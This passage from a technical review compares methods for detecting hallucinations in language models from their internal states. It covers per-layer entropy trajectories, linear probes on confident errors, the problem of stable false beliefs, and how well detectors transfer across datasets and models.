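For each model and dataset, the TriLens results include the single most informative layer, measured by residual-stream entropy. This was the last layer in four of the twelve cases. For those four, the table compares the AUROC with the last layer alone, with all layers, and with the attention and MLP readings added. Yang and colleagues do not make this comparison themselves.

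| | Last layer | All layers | All layers, three readings each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3-8B, HotpotQA | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The earlier layers help, but they add only 2 to 4 points on TriviaQA, where the model must rely on memory. The choice of token may matter more than the choice of layer. Length-normalized entropy also comes from the last layer, yet it reached 0.59 for Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, compared with 0.83 for the last-layer score in the table. The two measures presumably take or average the entropy at different token positions.

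Changes between layers seem to matter less than the uncertainty within each layer. Yang and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the quantity DoLa uses to choose a layer, the divergence of each layer's distribution from the final one. In Llama-3-8B, this network scored lower than TriLens on all four datasets, and combining the two changed the average by less than 0.001. However, the comparison favours TriLens because it has three readings per layer. Residual-stream entropy alone scored 0.85 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.87 for the divergence.

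Liu and colleagues report that, on the models' own answers, classifiers using only the layers before the last did better than those using only the last layer in all six models. However, the last layer's entropy and log-probability were the most important features in the full classifier on TriviaQA. The earlier layers also provide many more features, some from the second-to-last layer, which is close to the output. A better test is to add the earlier layers' features to the last layer's and measure how much the classifier improves.

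*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 kinds of features on seven datasets. One detector used the ten highest probabilities at the output, and another used the ten highest at every layer. When training and test questions came from the same dataset, adding the other layers reliably improved the AUROC, but measures of attention and simple averages of the raw states were hard to beat.

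*Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) finds that logit-lens confidence starts to separate right answers from wrong ones several layers before the output, but no single intermediate layer separates them as well as the last one.

### Stable false beliefs

A model that has learned a misconception as firmly as a fact may retrieve both in the same way, in which case the wrong answer will follow the path of answer A in the opening example. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports this problem for detectors based on internal states. They work best when the wrong answer has little to do with the question's subject, and poorly when it comes from the same recall process as correct answers. The paper concludes that internal states reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether that knowledge is true.

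The trajectory studies offer little evidence against this. Jiang and colleagues selected facts that the model could recall with another prompt, so the errors they studied were failures of recall rather than stable false beliefs. TriLens was mostly tested on recognising answers that the model had not chosen. In the confident answers that Huang and colleagues studied, the top token's lead showed the same late growth whether the answer was right or wrong.

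These errors matter more as models improve. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) points out that models increasingly decline to answer when they are unsure. The remaining errors are mostly confident ones, which measures of uncertainty at the output are least able to detect.

Raw activations may contain more information about confident errors than the output does. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested linear probes on questions about company accounts, which usually require a calculation. Wang counted an answer as confident if the model repeated it in all eight further attempts. Among these answers, the probes detected errors with an AUROC of 0.68–0.77, while the best signals from the output reached 0.55–0.63.

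Comparison with a score of 0.5 overstates the advantage. A probe trained on a model with random weights still reached about 0.63 on a sample of all answers by picking up surface features of the text. None of the trajectory studies reports this control, which matters most for TriLens. Probes also do not always beat the model's output. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), a correctness probe levelled off at about 0.66, no better than the model's stated confidence and token probabilities combined.

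*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones is often missing even from a model's internal states. Wang's results suggest that some of this information is present for calculation errors in which the model read the right numbers but applied the wrong operation. They do not show that a probe, let alone a trajectory of entropies, can detect a false fact that the model has learned.

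### Transfer to other questions and other models

Detectors usually lose accuracy on unfamiliar questions. The AUROC of Wang's probes fell by 0.07 to 0.16 when they were moved from one set of financial questions to another. Srey and colleagues found a clear drop for all kinds of detector, especially between formats such as multiple choice and written answers. Detectors that used raw states lost most of their advantage, while those that used simpler features, including the top ten output probabilities, declined less.

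They then took detectors trained on short answers and tested them on individual claims in longer texts, such as biographies and descriptions of cities. Performance was modest, and close to chance in some subjects. The simpler features, including the top probabilities from every layer, were among the best for Qwen3-8B. For Gemma and Llama models, measures that need no training, such as the output's entropy, were often as good or better.

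Detectors that use trajectories are harder to transfer between models. TriLens trains a separate classifier for each model, and its input has 84 numbers for Qwen2.5-7B and 126 for Gemma-2-9B. Rescaling the layers to relative depth would make the inputs the same length, but the informative layers would still not line up. On HaluEval, the best single layer was layer 1 of 42 in Gemma, layer 10 of 32 in Llama and layer 21 of 28 in Qwen.

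Srey and colleagues avoided this problem by passing one model's text through a second model and applying the second model's detector. Their results suggest that a detector can work without the internal states of the model that wrote the text, which would make it usable with closed models. But such a detector only measures how the second model processes a finished claim, so its success would not support the idea that the path by which the first model arrived at the claim reveals errors.
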